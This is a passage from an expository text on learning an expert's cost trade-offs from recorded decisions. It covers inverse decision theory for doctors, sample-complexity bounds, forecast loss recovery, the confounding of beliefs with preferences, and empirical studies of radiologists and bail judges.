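An optimal doctor treats a patient when the risk $q(x)$ is at least $c$. Each treated patient's risk is therefore an upper bound on $c$, and each untreated patient's risk is a lower bound. Suppose the riskiest untreated patient had an 8% risk and the least risky treated patient had a 12% risk. Then $c$ lies between 0.08 and 0.12. A missed heart attack is $(1-c)/c$ times as bad as a needless treatment, so this doctor regards it as between 7.3 and 11.5 times as bad.

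Those two patients determine the range, even if the archive holds thousands of others. A treated patient at 70% risk implies only that $c$ is at most 0.70, which already follows from the patient at 12%. A new patient narrows the range only if their risk is between 8% and 12%. If the doctor treats someone at 10%, the ratio must be at least 9, and if the doctor sends that person home, it must be below 9.

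A range of the same width tells the learner less about the ratio when $c$ is small. If the learner knows only that $c$ lies between 0.01 and 0.05, the ratio could be anything from 19 to 99. The learner needs to see decisions about patients whose risk is very low to find out how much a doctor dreads a very serious mistake.

### How many decisions are enough?

Swartz and Davies did not analyze how much data the method needs. Laidlaw and Russell did so for an optimal decision maker, on the assumption that the learner knows $q(x)$ for every case. The learner picks any estimate $\hat c$ that fits all the recorded decisions, so that every treated patient has a risk of at least $\hat c$ and every untreated patient has a lower one. Their Theorem 4.2 guarantees that $\hat c$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the true $c$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the number of recorded decisions $m$ satisfies

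$$m \;\ge\; \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\varepsilon}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in $c$ that the learner will accept, $\delta$ is the acceptable probability of a larger error, and the logarithm is natural. $p_c$ measures how common cases near the switching point are. The theorem requires that a random case fall within $\varepsilon$ above $c$ with probability at least $p_c\,\varepsilon$, and within $\varepsilon$ below $c$ with at least the same probability.

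Suppose $\varepsilon=0.02$, $\delta=0.05$ and $p_c=1$. Then at least one patient in 50 has a risk up to two percentage points above the switching point, and at least one in 50 has a risk up to two points below it. Since $\log 40$ is about 3.69, the learner needs 185 decisions. If $p_c=0.1$ instead, patients this close to the switching point are ten times rarer, one in 500 on each side, and the learner needs 1,845 decisions.

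If the archive contains at least one patient from the narrow band above $c$, the doctor treated that patient, so $\hat c$ cannot be more than $\varepsilon$ too high. If it contains at least one from the band below, the doctor did not treat that patient, so $\hat c$ cannot be more than $\varepsilon$ too low. The probability that none of $m$ patients falls in a given band is at most $(1-p_c\varepsilon)^m$, which is no more than $e^{-m p_c \varepsilon}$. With the stated number of decisions, this is at most $\delta/2$ for each band, so the probability that either band is empty is at most $\delta$.

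The guarantee covers every estimate that fits the records, even the worst one. A learner does better if it takes the midpoint between the highest risk among untreated patients and the lowest risk among treated ones. If risks are evenly spread around $c$ with $p_c=1$, about 75 decisions are then enough for the same precision and confidence.

No other method can improve on the form of the rule. Laidlaw and Russell prove that for any algorithm there is a decision problem, meeting the same conditions, in which fewer than

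$$\frac{\log(1/2\delta)}{8\,p_c\,\varepsilon}$$

decisions leave a probability above $\delta$ of an error of at least $\varepsilon$. For the numbers above, this comes to about 14 decisions when $p_c=1$ and 144 when $p_c=0.1$. There is a lot of room between 14 and 185, so the two theorems do not pin down the exact requirement. They do agree that it grows in proportion to $1/(p_c\,\varepsilon)$, which means that halving the error takes about twice as many decisions. The reason is that two doctors whose values of $c$ differ by four percentage points treat everyone alike except the patients in between. Until one of those patients turns up, nothing in the archive distinguishes the two doctors.

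Predicting the doctor's decisions takes fewer records than estimating $c$. To predict correctly in all but a share $\varepsilon$ of cases, a learner needs on the order of $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ records, regardless of $p_c$. When few patients are close to the line, the learner can predict nearly every decision and still estimate $c$ poorly. Laidlaw and Russell give several reasons for estimating $c$ anyway. Knowing it helps predict what the doctor would do with a different population, and lets a hospital compare the doctor's implicit trade-off with official guidelines. A learner that cannot copy the doctor everywhere also needs $c$ to weigh its own mistakes.

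### When the right answer is always clear

If the evidence always determines which answer is right, $q(x)$ is 0 or 1 in every case. Doctors with $c=0.01$ and $c=0.99$ then make identical decisions, since both treat exactly the patients who are having heart attacks.

Corollary 4.12 in the same paper states this formally. For any $\varepsilon$ below 1/4 and any algorithm, there is a value of $c$ for which the estimate is off by at least $\varepsilon$ with probability at least one half, however many decisions the algorithm is given. The records are the same under $c=1/4$ and $c=3/4$, so the algorithm's estimates are too. No estimate can be within $\varepsilon$ of both values, so for at least one of them the algorithm must fail at least half of the time.

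Laidlaw and Russell illustrate the difference with quarantine during an outbreak. Nobody would quarantine a traveler with a perfectly accurate negative test, whatever their views on public health and individual freedom. People disagree about a traveler with some symptoms and no test result, and their decisions about that traveler reveal something about how they weigh the two. Similarly, a jury's verdict on circumstantial evidence may reveal a good deal about how bad the jurors think it is to imprison an innocent person, but a conviction based on a confession and irrefutable evidence reveals little.

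Uncertainty is necessary, but some of the risks must also be close to $c$. Suppose that every patient at a clinic has a risk of either 2% or 60%, and that the doctor treats only those at 60%. Every case is uncertain, but even an unlimited number of them would show only that $c$ lies between 0.02 and 0.6. A missed heart attack might therefore be 49 times as bad as a needless treatment, or it might be less bad.

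Lieli and Stinchcombe (2012), in *On the Recoverability of Forecasters’ Preferences*, give the exact condition for predictions with two possible outcomes. An observer with unlimited data can determine the cutoff precisely only if the observed probabilities come arbitrarily close to it from both sides. For an archive to identify any possible cutoff, its probabilities must come arbitrarily close to every value between 0 and 1. Distinguishing two known candidates takes much less data. One decision about a patient whose probability is 5% is enough to tell a doctor with $c=0.01$ from one with $c=0.1$.

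### Why the impossibility result still holds

In the previous section, the utility gaps could be any positive numbers, and the expert's choices depended only on which decision was better. Inverse decision theory is consistent with that result, but it assumes that the gaps depend on a single unknown number and that the learner is given the risks as well as the list of decisions.

As noted earlier, the utility gap under a fixed cost table is $|q(x)-c|$. The formula comes from subtracting the expected cost of treating from the expected cost of not treating:

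$$(1-c)\,q(x) - c\,(1-q(x)) \;=\; q(x) - c\,q(x) - c + c\,q(x) \;=\; q(x) - c.$$

The sign of this difference determines the doctor's decision, and its size is the gap.

We can check this against the table of costs in the opening section. For a patient at 20% risk, the expected cost is $0.8\times2+0.2\times10=3.6$ with treatment and $0.2\times28=5.6$ without it, a difference of 2. The formula gives $|0.2-0.1|=0.1$, and multiplying by 20, which the scaling divided out, also gives 2.

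A balance scale works in a similar way. It shows only which side is heavier, but someone with a set of known weights can use it to find the weight of an object. The known risks are the weights, and $c$ is the object. An observer who didn't know the risks would see the result of every weighing but couldn't determine $c$, because they wouldn't know what it was weighed against.

Once the learner has $q$ and $c$, it can compute the gap in every case, including those far from the line. If $c$ lies between 0.08 and 0.12, the gap is between 0.78 and 0.82 for a mistake about a patient at 90% risk, and between 0.08 and 0.12 for one about a patient at 20%. An error in estimating $c$ changes each gap by at most the size of that error. Bhatia and colleagues' bound implies that if $\hat c$ is within 0.02 of the truth and the learned rule differs from the best allowed rule in a fifth of cases, the error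 adds at most 0.004 to the excess risk.

Even a rough range for $c$ can rule out the worst rules. Suppose that in the row of three clusters, where the learner can use only one cut-off, the risk of a heart attack is 90% on the left, 2% in the middle and 15% on the right. The doctor treats only the patients on the left and right. These decisions show that $c$ lies between 0.02 and 0.15. The table compares the three candidate rules at two values in that range.

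| Rule | Cluster it gets wrong | Average loss if $c=0.05$ | Average loss if $c=0.10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat on the left only | Right | 0.033 | 0.017 |
| Treat everywhere | Middle | 0.010 | 0.027 |
| Treat on the right only | Left | 0.283 | 0.267 |

A learner that knows the risks can discard the last rule, which is far worse than the others for every $c$ in the range. The choice between the other two depends on whether $c$ is above or below 0.085. The wrong choice adds at most 0.043 to the average loss, and a single decision by the same doctor about a patient with an 8.5% risk would show which rule to choose.

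### Costs that differ from case to case

The result depends heavily on the assumption of one shared $c$. The cost parameter might instead take a different value $c(x)$ for each patient, because a patient's age, other illnesses or family circumstances change how bad each mistake would be. Each decision would then give one inequality about one patient. If the doctor treats a patient at 20% risk, $c(x)$ is at most 0.2, and the gap is between 0 and 0.2. If the doctor does not treat, $c(x)$ is above 0.2, and the gap is between 0 and 0.8. These upper limits on the gap are informative, but decisions about other patients do not tighten them.

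A doctor's decisions can switch cleanly at one risk level even if the costs differ between patients. If the doctor treats every patient above 10% risk and none below, a shared $c$ of 0.1 fits the records, but so does any set of individual values $c(x)$ that lie below the risk of each treated patient and above the risk of each untreated one. If the records instead include a treated patient at 6% and an untreated one at 15%, no single $c$ fits both. Either the costs differ between the two patients, or the doctor made a mistake or had information that the records lack.

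The assumption can also fail more subtly, because the cost parameter compares the two mistakes within a case, not the seriousness of different cases. Suppose a bank considers either mistake ten times as serious on a 10,000-dollar loan as on a 1,000-dollar loan. The ratio between the costs of the two mistakes is the same for both loans, so the bank approves both at the same probability of repayment. In general, the gap is $s(x)\,|q(x)-c|$, where $s(x)$ is the overall size of the stakes. The bank's decisions do not depend on $s(x)$, so even if they reveal $c$ exactly, the learner still cannot tell which loan is safer to misjudge. A loan record usually includes the amount, but a patient's record may include no comparable measure of the stakes.

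Laidlaw and Russell consider an intermediate case in which $c$ differs between groups but is the same for everyone within a group. The learner divides the records by group and estimates $c$ separately in each. With the numbers used above, twenty groups would take about 3,700 decisions instead of 185, provided each group has enough patients near its own switching point. Finer groups need more records, and when each group contains only one patient, the learner again has only one inequality per patient. The estimates also can't be used to compare the stakes between groups, because the costs within each group are scaled to add up to 1.

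Laidlaw and Russell propose this version as a test of fairness. A hospital might want to know whether a doctor requires stronger evidence before treating uninsured patients, which would show up as a higher $c$ for that group. Comparing the shares of patients treated could mislead, because if uninsured patients arrive sicker, a doctor who applies the same threshold to everyone will treat a larger share of them. Laidlaw and Russell prove that if $c$ is equal across groups, the doctor's rule satisfies a standard criterion called group calibration, which requires decisions to follow a cut-off on a score, with each score corresponding to the same risk in every group. If $c$ differs between two groups and some patients have risks between the two values, the rule violates the criterion. This test doesn't depend on the relative stakes between groups.

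### What forecasts reveal about the forecaster's costs

Economists have studied the similar problem of inferring from a series of published forecasts how the forecaster weighs different errors. A manufacturer that predicts too little demand loses sales and customers, while one that predicts too much pays to make and store goods that nobody buys. These errors need not be equally costly. *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss* (Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer, 2005) showed how to estimate the parameters of the forecaster's loss function even when the observer does not know which model produced the forecasts.

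Their approach is easiest to follow for a loss that grows in proportion to the error, a case covered in an earlier draft, Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2002), in *Estimating Loss Function Parameters*. The forecaster loses $\alpha$ for each unit by which the forecast is too low, and $1-\alpha$ for each unit by which it is too high. Let $F$ be the probability that the outcome falls below the forecast. Raising the forecast slightly saves $\alpha$ per unit with probability $1-F$ and costs $1-\alpha$ per unit with probability $F$. The forecast is optimal when the two effects balance:

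$$\alpha(1-F) = (1-\alpha)F, \qquad\text{so}\qquad F=\alpha.$$

If underprediction is three times as bad as overprediction for a manufacturer, then $\alpha=0.75$, and the manufacturer should publish forecasts that turn out too high three times out of four.

An observer can therefore estimate $\alpha$ as the fraction of forecasts that turn out too high. If 150 of 200 do, the estimate is 0.75. The usual 95% margin for 200 independent forecasts is about 0.06 either way, so underprediction is between roughly 2.2 and 4.3 times as bad as overprediction. Unlike the doctor's observer, this one does not need to know the probabilities that the forecaster had in mind, because the observer can use the outcomes instead. However, halving the margin takes about four times as many forecasts, compared with twice as many decisions in Theorem 4.2.

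The same reasoning gives a partial test of whether a forecaster uses information well. If $\alpha$ is fixed, a good forecaster's predictions should be too high equally often, whatever was known when they were made. If they are too high 60% of the time in years that begin with a recession and 90% of the time in other years, no single $\alpha$ fits. Elliott and colleagues applied their methods to IMF and OECD forecasts of government budget deficits in the G7 countries, and found that allowing for unequal costs can significantly change the results of tests of rationality. A forecaster who looks irrational when both errors are assumed to be equally bad may consider one of them worse. Patton and Timmermann extended this work to forecasters whose loss function is unknown by replacing some assumptions about the loss with assumptions about the process being forecast.

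Lieli and Stinchcombe asked how much an observer could learn about a forecaster's loss with almost no assumptions about its form, if the observer saw the forecaster's full probability distribution each time. With two outcomes, the observer can learn the probability cutoff at which the forecaster's choice changes, which fixes the ratio of the two costs. With three or more, an observer who sees the forecaster's choice for every possible distribution may still not know the relative costs.

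Their example has three outcomes, which could stand for mild, moderate and severe illness. Two hypothetical nurses who assign patients to these grades have the following costs for confusing one grade with another.

| Confusion | Cost for one nurse | Cost for the other |
|---|---|---|
| Mild and moderate | 1 | 3 |
| Moderate and severe | 2 | 1 |
| Mild and severe | 3 | 4 |

One nurse thinks confusing moderate with severe is twice as bad as confusing mild with moderate, and the other thinks it is only a third as bad. Yet they make the same choice for every possible set of probabilities. In both columns, the grades can be placed as points on a line so that the cost of an error is the distance between them. The best choice is the median, the grade at which the cumulative probability reaches one half, and it depends on the order of the grades but not on their spacing. For example, if the probabilities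 are 40%, 20% and 40%, both nurses choose "moderate".

The proportional loss in the demand example has the same weakness. An observer can recover $\alpha$, but not the scale on which the forecaster measures errors. One manufacturer may care about errors in dollars and another about errors in the logarithm of dollars. They disagree about how much worse a large error is than a small one, but they publish the same forecasts if they share $\alpha$ and have the same information.

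Lieli and Stinchcombe prove that loss functions with this problem are very rare among all continuous ones, in a precise mathematical sense, but economists often use one of them, the proportional loss. For the other loss functions, an observer with varied enough data can recover everything except the overall scale. Their general guarantee requires distributions that come arbitrarily close to every possible one, including distributions confined to any subset of the outcomes. If the observer can assume a formula for the loss with a few unknown numbers, about as many suitably different distributions as there are unknowns will generally be enough, but the result then depends on the formula being right.

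These results concern what unlimited data would identify. In *Recovering Utility*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) point out that such identification does not guarantee that a finite set of choices will recover the utility function. They give sufficient conditions for recovery in several theories of choice under uncertainty. The main condition is that the payoffs are in money, so that everyone can agree that more is better.

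In practice, an observer often knows less about each case than the expert did. Lieli and Stinchcombe show that with two outcomes, the observer can still narrow the cutoff to a range. Suppose a hospital archive sorts patients into broad groups, while the doctor knows more about each patient. In one group, the average risk is 20% and the doctor treats half the patients. Every treated patient has a risk of at least $c$, so the group's average risk is at least $c/2$, and $c$ can be no higher than 0.4. In another group, the average risk is 10% and the doctor treats one patient in 20. Even if all the treated patients were certain to be having heart attacks, they would account for only half of the group's average risk. The untreated 95%, who all have risks below $c$, must account for at least the other half, so $c$ must be above 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. The observer can therefore infer, without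 estimating any individual patient's risk, that the doctor treats a missed heart attack as between 1.5 and 18 times as bad as a needless treatment.

Like all the methods above, that calculation still assumes that the doctor's own probabilities are correct. A forecaster who is too optimistic about demand can also forecast too high three times out of four. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, found that the standard tests of rationality give misleading results if the forecaster's loss is even slightly asymmetric, and so can hardly distinguish an irrational forecaster from one who considers one kind of error worse than the other.

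## Can the costs be separated from the expert's beliefs and skill?

Suppose a doctor treats exactly those patients whose true risk of a heart attack is at least 30%. If the doctor judges risks correctly, then $c=0.3$, and the doctor considers a missed heart attack a little over twice as bad as a needless treatment. A doctor with $c=0.1$ considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad, but would make the same decisions if they thought every risk was a third of its true size.

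| True risk | Risk as seen by an accurate doctor with $c=0.3$ | Risk as seen by a mistaken doctor with $c=0.1$ | Decision of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 5% | Do not treat |
| 24% | 24% | 8% | Do not treat |
| 30% | 30% | 10% | Treat |
| 60% | 60% | 20% | Treat |

In general, let $b(q)$ be the probability that the doctor assigns to a patient whose true risk is $q$, and suppose that $b$ increases with $q$. The doctor treats when $b(q)\ge c$. An observer can estimate the true risk $t$ at which treatment starts, and can do so more precisely with more records. But the observer learns only that $b(t)=c$, and for every possible $c$, some increasing function $b$ satisfies this equation.

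A learner that wants to serve the doctor's goals needs to know which explanation is right. Not treating a patient at 20% risk is correct if $c=0.3$ and a mistake if $c=0.1$. A learner that assumes the mistaken doctor is accurate will repeat the doctor's error with every patient whose risk is between 10% and 30%. It will also misjudge the utility gaps, estimating 0.6 for a patient at 90% risk when the gap is 0.8.

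### Any goal can explain any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a much more general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a *reward function* $R$, which scores every action in every situation, and a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward function into behavior and includes all the person's biases and errors. An observer sees the behavior $\pi=p(R)$ and tries to work out $R$. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer cannot help.

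Their first theorem states that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce $\pi$. They also construct three odd explanations that fit any behavior. Applied to the doctor, these are:

- The doctor cares about nothing and treats patients above 30% out of habit.
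- The doctor's only goal is to follow the rule "treat above 30%", and the doctor pursues it competently.
- The doctor's only goal is to break that rule, but the doctor always does the opposite of what would achieve it.

An agent that acts on a guess about the reward function can therefore do very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the agent does, some reward function that fits the behavior makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

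Choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out the odd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Adding a few instructions that apply the planner to the reward function turns this program into one that computes the behavior, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behavior itself. The three odd explanations come close to this minimum, because each consists of the behavior plus a few instructions. A realistic account of the doctor's aims and particular biases would be longer, according to Armstrong and Mindermann. Even if it were short, reversing both the goals and the planner would give an account of nearly the same length, in which the doctor wants heart attack patients to die but is so bad at achieving this that they survive.

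The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character long. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and claim their result only for "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has defined precisely. They also call their main propositions semi-formal. The argument about reversed goals is the hardest to avoid, since it needs only a language in which a minus sign adds little to a program's length.

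They conclude that the observer has to bring in normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the goals or the planner that do not follow from the behavior. People seem to share many of these, since they often agree about who is acting irrationally. For example, nobody who watched the doctor at work would seriously consider that the doctor is an incompetent murderer. So it matters how much the observer has to assume. The method of inferring $c$ from an optimal expert assumes that the expert minimizes expected cost using correct probabilities, but Laidlaw and Russell show that weaker assumptions can be enough.

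### Experts who ignore some of the evidence

Laidlaw and Russell's limited expert considers only certain decision rules and chooses the best of them for his or her own value of $c$. For example, a busy emergency doctor might look only at blood pressure and heart rate. Laidlaw and Russell's first model assumes that the learner knows which information the doctor uses.

Suppose an archive contains four equally common types of patient, who differ in heart rate and in the result of an ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity). The table gives each type's risk of a heart attack, using invented numbers.

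| | Abnormal ECG | Normal ECG | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast heart rate | 50% | 6% | 28% |
| Normal heart rate | 40% | 2% | 21% |

The doctor treats everyone with a fast heart rate and nobody else. If the doctor had used the ECG, no single $c$ would fit these decisions, because the doctor treats patients at 6% risk but not those at 40%. A learner that knows the doctor ignores ECGs can use the averages instead. It finds that $c$ lies between 0.21 and 0.28, so a missed heart attack is between 2.6 and 3.8 times as bad as a needless treatment. The learner can then improve on the doctor by treating only the patients with an abnormal ECG, which is the best decision for every $c$ in this range.

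Laidlaw and Russell call the numbers in the last column *induced posterior probabilities*. A patient's induced probability is the value of $c$ at which the best rule available to the doctor switches from treating that patient to not treating. It is well defined if raising $c$ never adds anyone to the patients treated under the best rule. This condition, called monotonicity, holds for a doctor who uses any fixed part of the record, and for one who compares a fixed score with a cutoff. Under monotonicity, their Theorem 4.7 guarantees the same precision from the same number of decisions as for an optimal doctor, except that $p_c$ now measures how common induced probabilities near $c$ are.

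In the second model, the learner does not know which information the doctor ignores. Sometimes the decisions reveal this. In the table above, they fit a doctor who uses heart rate alone, but not one who uses the ECG. But they would not reveal it if the risks were 60% or 20% for patients with a fast heart rate, depending on the ECG, and 10% or 2% for the rest. A doctor who uses both pieces of information and has $c=0.15$ would then treat exactly the patients with a fast heart rate. So would a doctor who ignores the ECG and has $c=0.35$, since the average risks in the two groups are 40% and 6%.

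Theorem 4.10 gives conditions under which the learner can still recover $c$. Monotonicity has to hold for every kind of doctor the learner considers possible, and there must be enough patients with induced probabilities close to $c$ on both sides. There is also a condition called *MD-smoothness*, where MD stands for minimum disagreement. The minimum disagreement between a rule and a class of rules is the smallest share of cases in which the rule differs from some member of the class. Let $h_c$ be the doctor's actual rule, and let $h_{c'}$ be the rule the same doctor would use if the cost parameter were $c'$. For every other kind of doctor, let $\tilde{\mathcal H}$ be the class of rules that such a doctor might choose at some cost parameter. The condition is

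$$\mathrm{MD}(h_{c'},\tilde{\mathcal H}) \;\le\; (1+\alpha|c'-c|)\,\mathrm{MD}(h_c,\tilde{\mathcal H}),$$

where the constant $\alpha$ limits how fast the disagreement can grow. In other words, if another kind of doctor could nearly reproduce the observed rule, that kind could also nearly reproduce the rules that go with other costs. The last example fails the condition. A doctor who uses the ECG and has $c'=0.3$ would treat only the patients at 60%, and no rule based on heart rate alone does that.

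It is easiest to see why the condition helps when another kind of doctor, with cost parameter $\hat c$, would make exactly the observed decisions. The disagreement on the right-hand side is then zero, so the condition makes it zero for every $c'$, including $\hat c$. The other kind of doctor could therefore have used $h_{\hat c}$, the first kind's best rule at $\hat c$, but the observed rule was at least as good at $\hat c$. The observed rule is therefore optimal for the first kind of doctor at both $c$ and $\hat c$. These values must be equal, because otherwise the first kind of doctor would change the decision for patients whose induced probabilities lie between them, and the theorem assumes that such patients exist.

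Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the number of decisions required to estimate $c$ to within $\varepsilon$ is

$$\left(\frac{\alpha}{\varepsilon}+\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{p_c},$$

where $d$ is at least the VC dimension, a standard measure of how varied a set of rules is, of all the rules under consideration. For small $\varepsilon$ the term $1/\varepsilon^2$ dominates, so halving the error takes about four times as many decisions. It takes only twice as many when the learner knows what the doctor ignores. If the doctor relies on a few items from a long record, the required number grows only with the logarithm of the record's length, under some further conditions.

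Laidlaw and Russell show that assuming the expert is nearly optimal does not identify $c$, even with unlimited data. Suppose that patients' risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A doctor with $c=0.1$ who starts treating at 30% has an excess risk of only $(0.3-0.1)^2/2=0.02$. If the learner knows only that the excess risk is at most 0.02, a doctor who starts treating at 30% could have any $c$ from 0.1 to 0.5.

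Laidlaw and Russell assume in both models that the doctor sets the best cutoff for whatever information the doctor uses. The doctor who mistakes every risk for a third of its true size doesn't do this, so either method would return $c=0.3$ when the true value is 0.1. They also assume that the expert minimizes expected loss, and leave other theories of choice under uncertainty, such as prospect theory, to future work. They concede that a learner rarely knows the true risks in practice.

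### When the decision hides the outcome

A learner usually has to estimate the true risks from recorded outcomes, and the expert's decision often determines whether anyone sees the outcome. For example, a court finds out whether a defendant would come back for trial only if the judge releases that person beforehand. The released defendants are not a fair sample of all defendants, because the judge met everyone in court and may have detained the people who seemed least reliable.

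Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, faced this problem when they studied radiologists who read chest X-rays in the emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration. Their main sample has 4,663,840 cases and 3,199 radiologists. Once a patient has taken antibiotics, it is often impossible to tell whether they had pneumonia, so the data show missed cases but not needless diagnoses. Chan and colleagues counted a case as missed if a patient left without a diagnosis of pneumonia and received one within the next 10 days. X-rays generally go to whoever is on call, so radiologists who work at the same place and time should see similar patients on average.

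Chan and colleagues found that the radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed it more often. If the radiologists had differed only in how much they worried about missing pneumonia, those who diagnosed it more often would have missed it less often. Some of them must therefore have been less able to tell sick patients from healthy ones.

To separate skill from costs, they assumed that the severity of a patient's condition follows a normal distribution and that pneumonia is present when it exceeds a level $\bar\nu$. The radiologist sees a signal whose correlation with severity, $\alpha$, measures skill. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the one in the smoothness condition.) A missed case is $\beta$ times as bad as a needless diagnosis, so the cost parameter is $c=1/(1+\beta)$. The radiologist should diagnose pneumonia when the signal is above

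$$\tau^*=\frac{\bar\nu-\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\;\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}\right)}{\alpha},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. At this cutoff the probability of pneumonia is exactly $c$. Each radiologist has a diagnosis rate and a miss rate, which provide two numbers from which to estimate the two unknowns $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

The radiologists' average skill was 0.85, ranging from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th. The average radiologist weighted a missed case 6.71 times as heavily as a needless diagnosis, and the 10th and 90th percentiles were 5.60 and 7.91. These weights correspond to a cost parameter of about 0.13 on average and roughly 0.11 to 0.15 for most radiologists. Differences in skill explained 39% of the variation in diagnosis rates and 78% of the variation in miss rates.

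With the estimated prevalence of 5.1% and $\beta=6.71$, the formula implies that a radiologist with a skill of 0.93 should diagnose about 9.5% of patients, and one with a skill of 0.76 about 12%. The less skilled radiologist is less sure that a patient is healthy, so they diagnose more people. An observer who assumed that both had a skill of 0.93 would conclude that the second radiologist considered a missed case about 12 times as bad as a needless diagnosis, nearly twice the true figure.

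This study separates costs from beliefs by assuming that radiologists know their own skill and how common pneumonia is. Suppose a radiologist with a skill of 0.93 and $\beta=6.71$ believes that his or her skill is only 0.76, and so uses the cutoff that suits a skill of 0.76. The miss rate will reveal the true skill, so the low cutoff will be attributed to costs and the estimate of $\beta$ will again be about 12. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that mistaken beliefs about one's own skill can have the same effect as different preferences. Their evidence that skill varies depends much less on this assumption, because it comes directly from the positive relation between diagnosis rates and miss rates.

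### What judges' decisions reveal

Random assignment can also put limits on the outcomes that nobody sees. Suppose a judge hears the cases of 100 defendants with similar files and releases 70, of whom 14 fail to appear in court. The other 30 might all have appeared, or none of them might have, so the failure rate for the whole group could be anything from 14% to 44%. Now suppose the court randomly assigns 100 similar defendants to a more lenient judge, who releases 90, of whom 20 fail to appear. Sampling error aside, this narrows the whole group's rate to 20% to 30%. The first judge's released defendants account for 14 of those 20 to 30 failures, so between 6 and 16 of the 30 detained defendants, or 20% to 53%, would have failed to appear.

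Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, uses such limits to test whether any cost parameter fits judges' decisions. Let $c$ be the cost of detaining someone who would have appeared, scaled as before. A judge with accurate beliefs detains defendants whose risk, given the file and anything else the judge noticed in court, is above $c$. In any group, the average risk is then at most $c$ among released defendants and at least $c$ among detained defendants. For the 100 defendants above, $c$ must lie between 0.20 and 0.53. If the same judge released another group with a failure rate of 60%, no single $c$ would fit both groups, whatever else the judge had noticed.

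This comparison requires the same $c$ to apply to both groups. Rambachan therefore assumes that some characteristics, such as a history of missed court dates, affect the judge's estimate of the risk but not how bad either mistake would be. This assumption separates costs from beliefs. If every characteristic could affect the costs, each group could have its own $c$, and comparing them would reveal nothing. The limits on the missing outcomes are also necessary, because without them one could always suppose that the judge had known exactly which defendants would fail to appear and had detained only those.

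Rambachan's data cover 569,256 cases heard by 265 judges in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The test used the 25 judges with the most cases, at least 5,000 each. Rambachan used a model trained on people whom other judges had released to sort defendants into ten levels of predicted risk, then looked for released defendants who were riskier than detained ones could have been. After a correction for testing many judges at once, 20% of the judges failed the test when race and age were allowed to affect the costs, 24% when only race was, and 32% when race and the seriousness of the charge were. These are lower bounds, since a judge can make mistakes that the test does not detect. The judges' implied beliefs varied too little between low-risk and high-risk defendants.

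However, the test cannot detect a judge who gets everyone's odds wrong by the same factor, because such a judge acts exactly like one with accurate beliefs and a different $c$. Rambachan gives the example of two defendants whose true risks of failing to appear are 80% and 20%. One judge might believe they are 67% and 33%, and another 75% and 43%. Both judges think the first defendant's odds are 4 times the second's, when they are 16 times as high. Rambachan's measure is the same for both judges. It shows that their beliefs vary too little, but not whether those beliefs are too high or too low overall.

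Judges may also have goals that the data omit. Suppose two defendants each have a 20% risk of failing to appear, and the judge releases one but detains the other, who seems likely to threaten a witness. A learner that considers only missed court dates would mistake this for an error about risk. Kleinberg and colleagues called this problem "omitted payoffs bias" in a 2018 study that compared the combined decisions of all New York judges with those of a machine learning rule. According to Rambachan, their conclusions about judges' mistakes assume that all judges have the same costs and private information, and that these costs do not vary between defendants. Rambachan's own test examines judges separately and allows their costs and private information to differ, but the data must still include the outcome that the judge cares about. The problem is less likely in New York, where judges are supposed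 to consider only the risk of failure to appear, and Rambachan found similar results when counting re-arrests as well.

Confusing beliefs with costs also affects how one interprets discrimination. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, note that racial bias can result from either preferences or inaccurate stereotypes. Suppose a judge detains white defendants once their actual risk reaches 40%, but Black defendants once theirs reaches 30%. The judge may consider it less bad to detain a Black defendant needlessly, or may overestimate Black defendants' risk by a third. Arnold and colleagues use the random assignment of judges to estimate the risks missing from the data, and they measure discrimination from either source. Laidlaw and Russell's proposed fairness test would attribute a difference in thresholds to costs, even if it arose because a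 doctor underestimated the risk of uninsured patients.

Rambachan also estimated what would happen if an algorithm replaced the judges who failed the test. If it took over only the decisions at the extremes of predicted risk, where the detectable mistakes occurred, the results were at least as good as the judges' own for every relative weight on missed court dates and detention that Rambachan considered, and the worst-case result improved by up to 20%. If the algorithm took over every decision, the worst-case result was better for some weights and up to 25% worse for others.

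## Do longer demonstrations or assumptions about the expert's goals fill the gap?

During a year of shopping trips or a walk across a house, an expert makes many choices, and the same goods or obstacles keep coming up. If each good or obstacle is always worth the same to the expert, every choice limits what those values could be. Economists have studied this kind of inference since the 1930s, using the choices shoppers make as prices change.

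### What purchases say about value

In the theory of *revealed preference*, a shopper buys the bundle of goods with the highest utility among those the budget covers. An observer sees the prices, budget and purchase on each trip, and looks for a utility function that explains every trip. Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2012), in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, summarize a theorem by Afriat: if a finite set of purchases fits some increasing utility function, it also fits one that is increasing, piecewise linear and concave. (For a single good, concave means that each extra unit adds no more utility than the one before.) A finite record of purchases therefore cannot rule out that the shopper's true utility is concave.

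Explaining past purchases is easier than predicting new ones. Beigman and Vohra proved in 2006 that if a buyer's utility can be any increasing function, no algorithm can guarantee useful predictions from a finite number of purchases for every possible distribution of prices and budgets. Zadimoghaddam and Roth conclude that the observer has to restrict which utility functions to consider.
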